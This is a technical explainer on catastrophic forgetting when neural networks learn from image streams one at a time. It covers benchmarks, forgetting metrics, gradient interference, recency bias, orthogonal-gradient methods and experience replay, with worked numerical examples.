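# Catastrophic forgetting when a neural network learns from images one at a time

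## What does it mean to learn from images one at a time, and what counts as forgetting?

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of accuracy on earlier material after a neural network trains on later material. It occurs in many kinds of network, but this report covers image recognition in which pictures arrive in order and the network updates on each one, or each small group, as it arrives. Such a sequence is called an image stream, and training in a single pass over a stream whose contents change is called online continual learning. After each update, the picture is no longer available unless a copy was stored. *Memory Efficient Experience Replay for Streaming Learning* (Hayes, Cahill and Kanan, 2018) gives the example of a child who teaches a toy robot the names of her new friends and immediately tests it. The robot needs to learn new names without being retrained from scratch overnight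 and without forgetting the names it learned earlier.

The problem is older than modern image recognition. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 sums involving the number one until it got them all right, then trained it on 17 sums involving the number two. After a single round of practice on the twos, it could no longer answer the ones. They also simulated an experiment on human memory in which people learn one list of word pairs and then a second list with the same cue words. After the same amount of practice on the second list, people still got about half of the first list right, but the network got almost none of it right. When McCloskey and Cohen mixed the two lists, the network learned both easily, so the forgetting came from the order of training rather than the amount of material. Adding hidden units, changing the learning rate and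 freezing connections did not solve the problem.

Roger Ratcliff reported similar results in 1990 for models of recognition memory. His larger networks retained items learned in groups better than items learned one at a time, though forgetting was still severe for the groups.

A network that learns from a stream of images has to balance plasticity, the ability to learn something new, with stability, the ability to keep what it has already learned. Researchers call this trade-off the stability-plasticity dilemma. Too much plasticity causes forgetting, and too much stability prevents new learning (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026, *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*). Because a network that never changes forgets nothing, tests of a remedy for forgetting must always check whether the network can still learn.

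### A network and one update

*DLER* (Lin, Feng and Lee, 2026) describes the network in two parts, a feature extractor and a classifier. The feature extractor takes an image $x$ and computes a vector $h$, the image's feature. In the experiments of Hayes and colleagues, this vector has 2,048 numbers. The classifier has a weight vector $w_i$ and a number $b_i$ for each class $i$, and gives the class the score $w_i \cdot h + b_i$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

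The loss measures how wrong the result is. For classification it is usually cross-entropy, which for one image equals $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct class. If the network gave the right answer 90%, the loss is about 0.1; if it gave 1%, the loss is about 4.6. Training computes the gradient of the loss, meaning the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise it fastest, and takes a step the other way:

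$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L$$

Here $\theta$ denotes all the weights in the feature extractor and the classifier, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The loss $L$ covers only the images in the current batch, so a step can make the network worse on older images.

### What a stream takes away

Ordinary training hides this weakness by shuffling the data, so that every batch holds a mixture of classes, and by going through the whole set many times. In *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification*, for example, Mai, Li and colleagues (2021) trained their offline reference network for 70 passes in batches of 128. Training on a stream involves neither shuffling nor repeated passes.

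A network can lose accuracy because it sees each image only once or because the classes arrive in order, and only the second loss is forgetting. On a stream made from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Mai and colleagues' offline network, which made many passes over the data, reached 49.7% accuracy. A network that updated on each batch as it arrived, one group of classes after another, reached 3.7%. Forgetting probably accounts for only part of that 46-point gap. Lin and colleagues ran a network through CIFAR-100 once with the images shuffled, so that every class kept appearing, and it reached only 17.3%. In class order it reached 5.9%. The two papers divided the stream differently, so comparisons between their results are only approximate, but most of the drop from 50% seems to come from making one pass instead of many, and a smaller part from the order.

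The very low scores are consistent with a network that remembers only the last group of classes it learned. Mai and colleagues used 20 groups of five classes, so a network that was right about three quarters of the time on the last group and never right on the other 19 would average just under 4%.

### How small is a batch?

*REMIND Your Neural Network to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Hayes, Kafle and colleagues, 2019) uses a strict sense of "one at a time", which it calls streaming learning. Each batch contains exactly one example, the learner gets a single pass through the data, and it can be tested at any moment. In incremental batch learning, by contrast, the learner gets a large chunk of data and may loop over it. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a chunk typically holds about 100,000 images from 100 classes. When Hayes and colleagues ran leading incremental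 batch methods on a stream, even the best lost more than 19% in accuracy. A method's performance on large chunks is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on a stream.

Most work called online continual learning falls in between. *MIST* (2026) describes the regime as "single-pass, small-batch", and the small batch is often ten images. Mai and colleagues' survey uses that figure, and Lin and colleagues use ten new images and ten stored ones at each step. *CARES* (2026) has a protocol with 32 of each. In the strict sense, batch size one means one *new* image per update, with or without stored images. The REMIND system therefore counts as learning one at a time, even though it mixes each new example with a set of old ones.

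The difference matters because a gradient averaged over ten images may combine several classes, while the gradient from one image pushes the network toward a single class. A result at batch size ten therefore suggests what would happen at batch size one, but it still needs to be tested there.

Online continual learning has no agreed definition. Bidaki, Mohammadkhah and colleagues (2025) reviewed 81 methods in *Online Continual Learning* and listed this among the field's gaps. They identified three usual conditions: the data arrive in small batches, different stages of the stream share no classes, and the model goes through the data only once. Some of the studies they reviewed drop the condition about classes.

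### What changes in the stream, and who supplies the labels

A stream of images can change by continually introducing new classes. In this class-incremental setting, the network must choose among all the classes seen so far, with no hint about which group of classes an image comes from. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) shows how much the hint matters. Suppose a network learns handwritten digits in pairs: 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, up to 8 and 9. If the tester reveals that an image belongs to the last pair, the network only has to tell an 8 from a 9. Without the hint, it must choose among all ten digits, which includes telling an 8 from a 3 even though the two never appeared together in training. Many early results came from tests with the hint, where methods score considerably higher.

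The classes in a stream can also stay the same while their appearance changes, such as when fog or camera blur affects images of cars and pedestrians. Researchers call this domain-incremental learning. Cossu and colleagues say it usually causes less forgetting because no wholly new concepts arrive.

In most online continual learning, each image comes with its correct class, which the loss above requires. A network already deployed in a car receives images without labels. Test-time adaptation updates a deployed network on the unlabelled images it has to classify, often by treating the network's own prediction as the correct label (a pseudo-label). Unlabelled streams mostly bring new conditions rather than new classes, because a network cannot learn the name of a new class from an image without a label.

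### The main test streams

Four test streams supply much of the evidence about forgetting on images.

- **Split CIFAR-100** cuts CIFAR-100 into groups of classes that arrive one after another. The full set has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels square, as *Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) describes it. Mai and colleagues cut it into 20 groups of five classes, Lin and colleagues into ten groups of ten, and the *CARES* protocol into five groups of 20, so scores from different papers are seldom comparable.
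- **Streaming ImageNet**, in the form that Hayes and colleagues use for REMIND, starts with ordinary offline training on 100 classes and then feeds in the other 900 one image at a time, in groups of 100 classes. The network does not begin from nothing, which makes this stream kinder than its size suggests.
- **ImageNet-C** consists of ImageNet's validation images with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur, snow and fog, each at five strengths.
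- **ACDC** is a set of 4,006 driving images from Switzerland, split almost evenly between fog, night, rain and snow, in which the task is to assign every pixel to one of 19 classes such as road or person.

Researchers use ImageNet-C and ACDC as streams of images, though neither was designed mainly for that. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C to test already trained networks, and wrote that networks should not train on its images (*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, 2019). *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022) put the corrupted images in sequence, one type of corruption after another, and let the network adapt to them without labels. It did the same with ACDC, using a batch size of one. Batches are often larger on ImageNet-C. For example, *Reshaping the Online Data Buffering and Organizing Mechanism for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*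 (2024) used 64 images at a time.

Labels are scarce in practice because images take so long to annotate. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) report in *ACDC* that annotating one image took 3.3 hours on average. They picked their images from video but kept any two from the same recording at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart. Consecutive images in an "ACDC sequence" of these labelled images therefore differ much more than consecutive frames from a car's camera.

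### Measuring what is lost

Suppose a network learns one group of classes, then a second, and someone tests it on held-out images after each.

| | Accuracy on group 1 | Accuracy on group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| After learning group 1 | 80% | not yet learned |
| After learning group 2 | 30% | 70% |

The final average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, (30 + 70) / 2 = 50%. Forgetting is the drop in accuracy on group 1, 80 − 30 = 50 points. The two numbers match by coincidence. If accuracy on group 2 were 90%, the average would be 60% and forgetting would still be 50 points.

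For longer streams Chaudhry and colleagues write $a_{k,j}$ for the accuracy on group $j$ after training up to group $k$. With $T$ groups, the final average accuracy and the forgetting of group $j$ are

$$A_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{T,j}, \qquad f_j = \max_{l<T} a_{l,j} - a_{T,j}$$

and the usual headline figure averages $f_j$ over every group except the last, which the network has had no time to forget.

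Forgetting can be measured from the network's best past accuracy on a group, as the "max" does, or from its accuracy just after learning that group. Chaudhry and colleagues give an example in which accuracy on the first group is 70%, 80%, 60% and then 50% as the network learns four groups in turn. Forgetting is 30 points by the first measure and 20 by the second. Cossu and colleagues use the second measure but flip the sign, so their "backward transfer" would be −20 points. Papers use both conventions, so a gap of a few points between two papers may come only from this difference.

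A low forgetting score can also mean that the network learned little in the first place. A network that peaks at 35% on group 1 and ends at 30% has lost only five points, yet it ends up no better on group 1 than the network in the table. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore add a measure called intransigence, the shortfall on a new group compared with a network trained on all the data together. If that reference network would get 85% on group 2, the network in the table has an intransigence of 15 points. Mai and colleagues found unusually low forgetting in methods that use distillation, which trains a network to reproduce the outputs of an earlier copy of itself, and attributed it to a failure to learn the new classes.

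Class-incremental scores can also fall without any forgetting, because the network has to choose among more classes as new groups are added. If each group has five classes, the 80% in the table comes from a choice among five and the 30% from a choice among ten. The accuracy of random guessing would fall from 20% to 10%. So part of the 50-point drop comes from the harder choice, and the standard formula doesn't correct for this. Final averages also don't show dips in the middle of the stream, which is why some researchers test after every update.

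Studies of unlabelled streams usually use a different kind of score. *On the Road to Online Adaptation for Semantic Image Segmentation* (2022) allows one training step per image and scores the network's pixel labels for each image as it arrives, by how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. This measures how accurately the network labels images in the current weather. Finding out whether a network that does well in fog can still label a clear street requires going back and testing it on one. The *Reshaping* paper partly tests for this by cycling through ACDC's four conditions ten times, so that fog returns after night, rain and snow.

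### What a system keeps, and what moves

A memory bank is any store of past information, such as images, features, outputs or class averages. Mai and colleagues' definition also includes a copy of the network from the previous step. The most common kind is a replay buffer, which holds past examples so that the training program can mix some of them into later updates. Bidaki and colleagues count replay in 62 of the 81 methods they cover.

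A prototype is one vector that stands for a class, often the average of the class's features, but usage varies. In the 2018 paper by Hayes, Cahill and Kanan, a class can have many prototypes, each made by merging several similar examples. The REMIND paper uses the word for class averages and also for the raw images that other methods select for storage.

"Drift" causes more confusion because it has two meanings. In work on data streams, it normally means a change in the data. Cossu and colleagues, for instance, use "real drift" for cases where the correct answer for the same input changes, and "virtual drift" for cases where new kinds of input appear but the old answers stay right. In work on forgetting, it often means a change in the network's feature or output for a fixed image, such as a photograph of a cat, as training goes on. Here, "drift" means this change in the network, and a change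 in the data is called a change in the stream. A semantic-consistency loss is any extra loss term that penalises drift by keeping an image's output or feature close to what the network previously produced for that image.

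## Why can one update on a new image erase what was learned before?

The more a network relies on the same weights for a new image and an old one, the more an update on the new image harms its performance on the old one. A short calculation gives the size of the harm.

### One step, worked through

Suppose a network has a single output $f(x)$ and has already learned an old image $A$. A new image $B$ arrives with target $y_B$. If the loss is half the squared error, $L = \frac{1}{2}(f(B) - y_B)^2$, its gradient is the error on $B$ times the gradient of the output on $B$:

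$$\nabla L = (f(B) - y_B)\,\nabla f(B)$$

The update subtracts $\eta$ times this vector from the weights. The vector $\nabla f(A)$ lists how sensitive the output on $A$ is to each weight, so for a small step the output on $A$ changes by

$$\Delta f(A) \approx -\eta \,\big[\nabla f(A) \cdot \nabla f(B)\big]\,(f(B) - y_B)$$

The dot product in square brackets, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly a step on one image changes the output on another. The kernel is zero if the two outputs depend on the weights in unrelated ways, so $A$ keeps its output. If they depend on the same weights in the same way, the correction for $B$ also changes the output for $A$, regardless of what the correct answer for $A$ is.

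This can happen even in a model with two weights. Let $f(x) = w \cdot x$, where each "image" $x$ is a pair of numbers. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights is $x$, so the kernel for images $A$ and $B$ is $A \cdot B$ and the formula is exact. Start with $w = (0.5, 0.5)$ and an old image $A = (1, 1)$ whose target is 1. The model outputs 1, which matches the target. The new image $B = (1, 0)$ has target −1, but the model outputs 0.5, an error of 1.5. With a learning rate of 0.5, the update subtracts $0.5 \times 1.5 \times (1, 0) = (0.75, 0)$ from the weights, which leaves $w = (-0.25, 0.5)$. The output on $A$ falls from 1 to 0.25.

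| | Weights | Output on A (target 1) | Output on B (target −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| After one step on B | (−0.25, 0.5) | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| After many steps on B | (−1, 0.5) | −0.5 | −1 |
| Weights that fit both | (−1, 2) | 1 | −1 |

The weights in the bottom row fit both images, so the model has enough capacity for both. Training on $B$ alone never reaches those weights, because $B$'s second number is zero and the second weight never changes. Alternating between $A$ and $B$, as replay does with stored images, reaches them. If the new image had been $B = (1, -1)$, its dot product with $A$ would have been zero. The same step would have moved the weights to (0, 1), fitted $B$ exactly and left the output on $A$ at 1.

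Many papers work with losses instead of outputs. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) gives the first-order change in an old task's loss as minus the learning rate times the dot product of that loss's gradient and the update direction. A negative dot product means the update interferes with the old task, and a positive one means it helps. This formula misses damage to anything the network has learned perfectly. The error on $A$ starts at zero, so the gradient of its loss is also zero and the formula predicts no change, but the loss on $A$ rises from 0 to 0.28, all of it from the second-order term.

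Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, gives an exact expression for this case. If the features stay fixed and the model fitted the old task perfectly, a weight change $\Delta$ raises the old squared loss by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top \Sigma_A\, \Delta$$

where $\Sigma_A$ is the average of $\phi(x)\phi(x)^\top$ over the old task's features $\phi(x)$. For the single image $A$ this is half the squared change in output, $\frac{1}{2} \times 0.75^2 = 0.28$. The expression is zero when the weights move only in directions that the old features do not use. In the example that direction is (−1, 1), and it leads straight from the starting weights to (−1, 2), so the model could have learned $B$ without any loss on $A$.

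In a network with many classes, the kernel becomes a matrix with one entry for each pair of class scores, and the error becomes a vector. The doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) derives this multi-class form and illustrates it on handwritten digits. One training step on a picture of a 4, with a deliberately large learning rate, also raised the probability of "4" on a picture of a 9, but hardly changed the predictions for a 0. The damage therefore falls mostly on old images that the network treats as similar to the new one, and these often look similar to people too.

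### Why the newest classes win

With softmax and cross-entropy, the gradient on each class score is the probability the network gave that class, minus one if the class is correct. If the probabilities for three classes are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the third class is correct, the gradient is (0.5, 0.3, −0.8). Updates go against the gradient, so the third score rises and the other two fall, even though the image contained no evidence about how to recognise those two classes. Guo, Liu and Zhao (2023), in *Dealing with Cross-Task Class Discrimination in Online Continual Learning*, point out that when a network trains only on new classes, every image lowers the scores of the old classes. This causes recency bias, a tendency to assign images to the most recently learned classes.

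The push reaches old images through the classifier's weights. If the features stay fixed, one step on a new image with feature $h$ changes the score of class $i$ on an old image with feature $h'$ by

$$-\eta\,(p_i - y_i)\,(h \cdot h' + 1)$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the new image's correct class and 0 for the rest, and the extra 1 comes from the classifier's bias term $b_i$. Take a learning rate of 0.1 and $h \cdot h' = 4$. An old image of class 1 then loses 0.25 from its class 1 score and gains 0.4 on class 3, so a single step shifts the comparison by 0.65 in favour of the new class. In the widely used ResNet networks the features contain no negative numbers. The product $h \cdot h'$ therefore can't be negative, and every image of a new class pushes every old image in this direction. The pushes get weaker as the network stops giving old classes any probability on new images, but by then the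 old scores have already fallen.

The bias is visible in trained networks. *New Insights on Relieving Task-Recency Bias for Online Class Incremental Learning* (2023) reports that the classifier weights for new classes were on average much larger than those for old ones. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, trained a network on the digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9. Afterwards it classified every test image of an old digit as one of the new digits. When they limited its choices to the old digits, it got 29.8% right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, so it had also lost much of its ability to tell the old digits apart.

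Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier classes, gave a different result. The network got 84.4% right when it could choose only among the old digits, but with all ten available it still assigned 98.7% of the old images to new digits. In this case recency bias accounts for most of the error, because the network could still tell the old digits apart.

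Freezing the feature extractor doesn't remove the bias either, because the classifier still changes. In *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (2026), training the whole network on a CIFAR-100 stream gave an average accuracy of 19.7%, while training only the classifier gave 49.7%. But by the end of the stream, the accuracy of the network with frozen features had fallen to 23.1%. Some of that fall comes from the growing number of classes, but freezing the features clearly did not prevent it.

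One remedy is to leave absent classes out of the loss. *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026) describes a version in which the softmax covers only the classes in the current batch, so a new image cannot lower the score of a class absent from the batch. This fails when the batch is a single image, because a softmax over one class always gives that class a probability of 1, so the loss is zero and the network learns nothing. The method therefore needs stored images of other classes in the same batch as the new one.

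The same paper lists another option, which is to use separate softmaxes for old and new classes. New images then lower the scores of only other new classes, but the network isn't trained to choose between an old class and a new one. Guo and colleagues regard that choice as a separate problem from forgetting. Even a network that remembered its old classes perfectly would struggle to tell them from new ones if it had never trained on both together.

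### Why the order of the images matters

Shuffled training involves the same downward pushes, but upward ones balance them. Suppose a network has ten classes and gives each a probability of 0.1. In a shuffled set of ten images, one from each class, the nine other images each lower the "cat" score by 0.1 units and the cat image raises it by 0.9, so the net change is zero. If all the cat images come first, the later images only lower the score. When Guo and colleagues trained on all of CIFAR-100 together, the upward and downward pushes on each class were nearly equal. When the classes arrived in groups, the downward pushes on old classes were larger, even with a buffer of 1,000 stored images.

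Video makes the imbalance worse because consecutive frames from a camera may be almost identical, whereas two photographs of dogs usually differ in pose, background and lighting. Gradients from almost identical frames point the same way, so a hundred frames of one room can amount to a hundred steps in one direction.

*Learning from One Continuous Video Stream* (Carreira, King and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic study of this. The researchers joined separate videos into two long streams. One came from Ego4D, over 3,000 hours of everyday activity filmed with head-mounted cameras, and the other from ScanNet, about 20 hours of footage from inside buildings. Models processed 24 hours of a stream in order, four frames at a time, and learned to predict future frames, the depth of each pixel or the type of object it belonged to. The researchers measured performance on that stream and on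 a held-out stream where the model could not update. They set forgetting aside to ask whether a model could learn at all under these conditions, so the held-out score is only an indirect sign of how much learning from the current scene harms performance on others.

They compared consecutive gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. With shuffled clips, the similarities formed a bell curve, centered around zero according to later work. The similarities were very high on the continuous stream. The lengths of the gradients and their variance did not differ strongly between the two, so the problem was the gradients' direction.

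Momentum made the problem worse. Many optimisers, including Adam, use momentum, which adds a running average of past gradients to each step. This smooths out noise on shuffled data, but on video it probably moves the weights further in a direction they have already followed too far. RMSprop, an optimiser without momentum, did considerably better.

Updating less often also helped on new scenes. When the larger of two models labelled objects in ScanNet, updating after every step gave an overlap with the true regions of 0.457 on the stream and 0.251 on held-out video. Collecting gradients over 16 steps before each update lowered the stream score to 0.302 but raised the held-out score to 0.280. The frequently updated models also appeared to have a recency bias on a scale of seconds. They had learned to strongly favour objects from the current scene, and marked them in held-out clips that did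 not contain them.

Carreira and colleagues combined RMSprop, infrequent updates and pretraining on video prediction. On the continuous stream, this setup scored 0.463 in-stream and 0.312 on held-out video when labelling objects one step ahead. A standard setup with shuffled clips and batch size one scored 0.376 and 0.302. These scores overstate how well the new setup overcame the problems of learning from ordered video, because the two setups had different pretraining and the new one did better still on shuffled clips. On Ego4D, the shuffled setup predicted held-out frames more accurately. The in-stream scores are also hard to interpret, because a baseline that ignored the video and repeated the most common recent label scored 0.547, higher than any of the trained models.

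### Removing the repeated part of the gradient

Han, Gokay and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Streaming Video with Orthogonal Gradients*, dealt with the correlation directly. Their method keeps a running average $c$ of past gradients and removes from each new gradient $g$ the part that points along it:

$$u = g - \frac{g \cdot c}{c \cdot c}\,c$$

The optimiser then uses $u$ in place of $g$. If the average is (1, 0) and the new gradient is (1, 0.2), $u$ is (0, 0.2). When the gradients are unrelated, $u$ is almost the same as $g$.

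In the two-weight example, a second copy of $B$ right after the first would produce a gradient in the same direction, and the method would discard all of it. The output on $A$ would stay at 0.25 instead of falling to −0.5. But the output on $B$ would stay at −0.25, far from its target of −1, so the method protects what was learned on $A$ but learns less from repetition.

The largest gain came in a test close to forgetting in the ordinary sense. Han and colleagues started with a network pretrained on ImageNet. A nearest-neighbour classifier using its features had 74.4% accuracy on ImageNet. They then trained the network without labels on a single video of a walk through Venice, 1 hour and 50 minutes long, with the frames in order. ImageNet accuracy fell to 1.8% with the standard optimiser AdamW and to 51.8% with the orthogonal version of AdamW, which is still 23 points below where it started.

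Elsewhere the gains were modest:

| Test | AdamW | Orthogonal AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Action recognition after training on ordered clips, 512 per batch, each from a different video | 30.3% | 32.6% |
| The same with 128 clips per batch | 41.6% | 44.0% |
| Error in predicting held-out Ego4D frames (lower is better) | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| ImageNet classification with shuffled images | 77.8% | 76.5% |

Cutting the batch from 512 clips to 128, with four times as many updates, helped far more in the action test than changing the optimiser did. When each batch instead held successive clips from the same videos, the orthogonal version did slightly worse than AdamW at 128 clips. Han and colleagues also tested whether their method helped only by effectively lowering the learning rate. Shrinking the steps whenever consecutive gradients were similar recovered only part of the gain on Ego4D, so removing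 the repeated direction has a further benefit. Every experiment on ordered video combined at least 16 clips or steps in each update, so the method remains untested at a true batch size of one.

### Which old outputs are most at risk?

The one-step formula extends to whole tasks if the kernel stays constant during training. That is a good approximation for very wide networks whose features barely move. Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, made this assumption and defined forgetting as the sum of squared changes in the outputs on the old task. For one new task after an old one, their upper bound is

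$$\text{forgetting} \;\le\; \sigma^2 \cos^2\theta \;\lVert r \rVert^2$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how strongly the old outputs respond to the weights, $\theta$ is the smallest angle between the weight directions that the two tasks use, and $r$ is the new task's error, rescaled by how strongly its own outputs respond to the weights. In the two-weight example, $\sigma^2$ is 2, $r$ is −1.5, and the angle between $A$ and $B$ is 45 degrees, so $\cos^2\theta$ is 0.5 and the bound is 2.25. Training on $B$ until the network fits it changes the output on $A$ from 1 to −0.5, and the square of that change is also 2.25.

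Doan and colleagues conclude that forgetting increases as tasks align, but similar tasks do not always harm each other. If the network already gives the right answers on the new images, the error is zero and the weights do not change. The danger arises when similar inputs need different answers, such as when the network learns a new breed of dog after several old ones.

The theory also explains why projection can help. Orthogonal Gradient Descent, which Farajtabar and colleagues proposed in 2020, stores output gradients from old examples and removes the part of each new gradient that lies along them. Han and colleagues' method instead removes the direction of recent gradients, whatever their source. In the two-weight example, a projected step on $B$ would move the weights to (0.125, 0.875), which would keep the output on $A$ at 1 and move the output on $B$ half as far as an ordinary step.

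In June 2026 Hidekel and Raviv used closely related mathematics to predict how each old output would change. If training on the new task runs until the loss stops falling, the change in the old outputs is

$$\Delta f_A = -K_{AB}\,(K_{BB} + \lambda I)^{-1}\, r_B$$

where $K_{AB}$ holds the kernel between every old and new image, $K_{BB}$ holds it between the new images, $r_B$ is the error on the new images before training on them, and $\lambda$ is the strength of an optional penalty on moving the weights. In the two-weight example with no penalty, this gives −1 × 1 × 1.5 = −1.5, which is the full fall from 1 to −0.5. Everything on the right is available before the first new step, provided that the new images are already at hand. In a stream they are not, and each image gets one step, so the one-step formula describes the stream more closely.

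Hidekel and Raviv found that forgetting concentrates in a few output directions. An output direction is a pattern of change across all the old images and classes, such as the score for "7" falling on many images together. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, one to six directions accounted for 50% to 90% of the squared change in the outputs. In a closer test on digits, where the old outputs formed a list of 500 numbers, one direction accounted for 78% of the change.

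Part of this concentration could come from the network itself, since trained networks respond much more strongly in some directions than in others. To test this, the kernels were kept and the new task's real errors were replaced with random ones of the same size. It then took 217 directions to account for 90% of the change, compared with four for the real errors. Much of the concentration therefore comes from the match between what the new task needs and what the old outputs depend on. The number of vulnerable directions grows with the number of classes, however. For a frozen feature extractor, the paper's rule of thumb is 10 to 50 directions with ten classes and 100 to 500 with a hundred.

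The prediction is exact when the features are frozen, the classifier is linear, the loss is squared error and training on the new task has converged. In tests on frozen image networks, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual changes was 0.994 for a ResNet-18 and within a few millionths of 1 for two larger networks on a ten-group stream. Once the feature extractor also trains, the formula is only a local approximation around the starting weights. It worked well in small networks trained from scratch, but the kernel can change as the features do. The strength of the kernel between two tasks predicted the amount of forgetting well on digits (rank correlation 0.88) but only weakly on CIFAR-10 (0.36). Störk reports that the correlation between predicted and actual forgetting dropped to about 0.4 in deep networks when the prediction treated the features as fixed.

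Most networks that learn images from scratch move their features, and this changes how much they forget. In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) varied a setting that controls how far the features move. When the CIFAR-10 images were shuffled, more movement always lowered the error. When the classes came in sequence, forgetting rose sharply once the setting passed a critical level, and final accuracy was highest at about a tenth of the full setting. The theories with a constant kernel apply below the critical level, where forgetting is mildest.

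The case $B = (1, -1)$ is also less reassuring for networks with several layers. *Novelty geometry, plasticity locus, and interference in hierarchical neural networks* (2026) analyses linear networks of this kind when a new input is at right angles to all the old ones. Training only the first layer on the new input leaves every old output unchanged. Training all the layers can also strengthen connections in later layers, which changes the outputs for old inputs that share those connections.

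Even so, old and new learning seem to compete for a small set of directions even in networks whose features change during training. Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked for such directions in the weights of a ResNet-18 that learned CIFAR-100 in four groups of 25 classes. Before training, the strengths of nearly all of a layer's directions fall within a range that random matrix theory predicts. Training moves a minority outside that range. In one layer, the parts of the weight matrix that involved the strongest directions made up 11% of its entries but accounted for 39% of the squared weight change while the network learned the second group. Before the network had trained on the second group's images, they already activated those directions about six to seven times as strongly as ordinary directions.

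When Kallel and colleagues blocked updates along the directions outside the random range, the network forgot 28% of what it had gained from learning each group, measured by the loss, instead of 54%. When they blocked the same number of ordinary directions, it forgot 51%. The final loss on the new groups was almost the same as under ordinary training. Each group had its own classifier, so the test excluded bias toward recently learned groups. The network still forgot 28% because changes along other directions can also alter the features that old classes depend on.

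## How does replay counter forgetting, and how well does it work?

Replay trains a network on stored old images while it learns new ones. Projection methods restrict where the weights can move, whereas replay leaves them free and puts old images back into the loss, so that training also corrects errors on them. The basic method, experience replay, repeats four steps for each image in the stream:

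1. Receive a new image $x$ with its label $y$.
2. Draw $k$ images at random from the buffer.
3. Take one gradient step on the combined loss for the new image and the stored ones.
4. Decide whether to store the new image and, if the buffer is full, which stored image to discard.

The combined loss is

$$L = \ell(x, y) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ell(x_i, y_i)$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy for one image and $(x_i, y_i)$ are the stored images with their labels. Here the new image counts as much as all the stored ones together. Another common version averages over all $k+1$ images. With ten new and ten stored images per step, the two versions differ only in scale. With one new image and ten stored ones, the new image gets half of the weight in the first version and an eleventh in the second, so at batch size one the choice affects how fast the network learns new material.

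### The two-image example with replay

One step on $B$ moved the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (−0.25, 0.5) and lowered the output on $A$ from 1 to 0.25. If the program replays $A$, the error is −0.75. With the same learning rate of 0.5, the update adds 0.375 to both weights.

| | Weights | Output on A (target 1) | Output on B (target −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| After one step on B | (−0.25, 0.5) | 0.25 | −0.25 |
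| After replaying A | (0.125, 0.875) | 1 | 0.125 |
| After ten such pairs of steps | (−0.92, 1.92) | 1 | −0.92 |
| Limit | (−1, 2) | 1 | −1 |

Replaying $A$ restores its output completely but undoes half of the progress on $B$. The output on $B$ is still lower than its original 0.5, and each further pair of steps removes a quarter of the remaining error. With repeated alternation, the weights therefore approach (−1, 2), the values that fit both images.

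Experience replay trains on both images in each step instead of alternating between them. In this example, the first combined step is no better than a step on $B$ alone. The error on $A$ starts at zero, so the gradient of its loss is also zero, and the weights still move to (−0.25, 0.5). The loss on $A$ starts to pull the weights back only at the second step. For images that the network has already fitted perfectly, replay therefore corrects forgetting only after it has begun.

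### How many stored images per step?

Replaying $k$ stored images with each new one takes about $k+1$ times as much computation as training without replay, because each step processes $k+1$ images. With ten new and ten stored images per step, the computation doubles. *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* (Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues, 2022) reports about 8 trillion arithmetic operations for a single pass through CIFAR-10 without replay and 17 trillion with it. At a batch size of one, replaying ten stored images per new image would multiply the computation by eleven, while replaying one would double it.

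In their 2018 paper on streaming, Hayes and colleagues replayed the entire buffer after every new example. This was feasible because the feature extractor was a fixed, pretrained network and only a small classifier on top of it kept learning. They divided the classifier's accuracy by that of a classifier trained offline, and averaged this ratio over the stream. When the images arrived class by class, the mean over three datasets was 0.22 without a buffer, 0.80 with a limited buffer of randomly kept examples, and 0.99 when the program stored and replayed everything. However, the computation needed for complete replay grows quickly with the length of the stream, and 6,000 examples require about 18 million presentations.

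Some of that improvement does not come from reducing forgetting. One of the three datasets had about 30 training images for each of 200 bird species. Without a buffer, the classifier scored 0.03 on this dataset whether the images came in class order or shuffled, and complete replay raised both scores to about 0.95. Replay evidently helped here mainly by letting the classifier train on each image many times.

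The REMIND system replays only a random selection of its stored examples at each step. According to *Class Incremental Online Streaming Learning* (2021), it also freezes the network's early layers and updates only the later ones. Each replayed example therefore takes less computation.

A larger $k$ can be useless or harmful when the buffer is small. Caccia and colleagues tested replay on CIFAR-10, with two new classes at a time, and raised $k$ from 0 to 40 as the stream went on so that old and new classes appeared equally often. With 20 stored images per class, plain replay ended at 21.0% accuracy, compared with 26.7% in their main comparison, which kept $k$ at ten. With 100 images per class, the two results were almost the same, at 37.8% and 38.7%. Repetition is a plausible explanation, though the experiments may have differed in other ways. With $k$ at 40 and 200 images in the buffer, each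 stored image returns about 200 times while the network learns the last two classes.

### Memorised images and outnumbered classes

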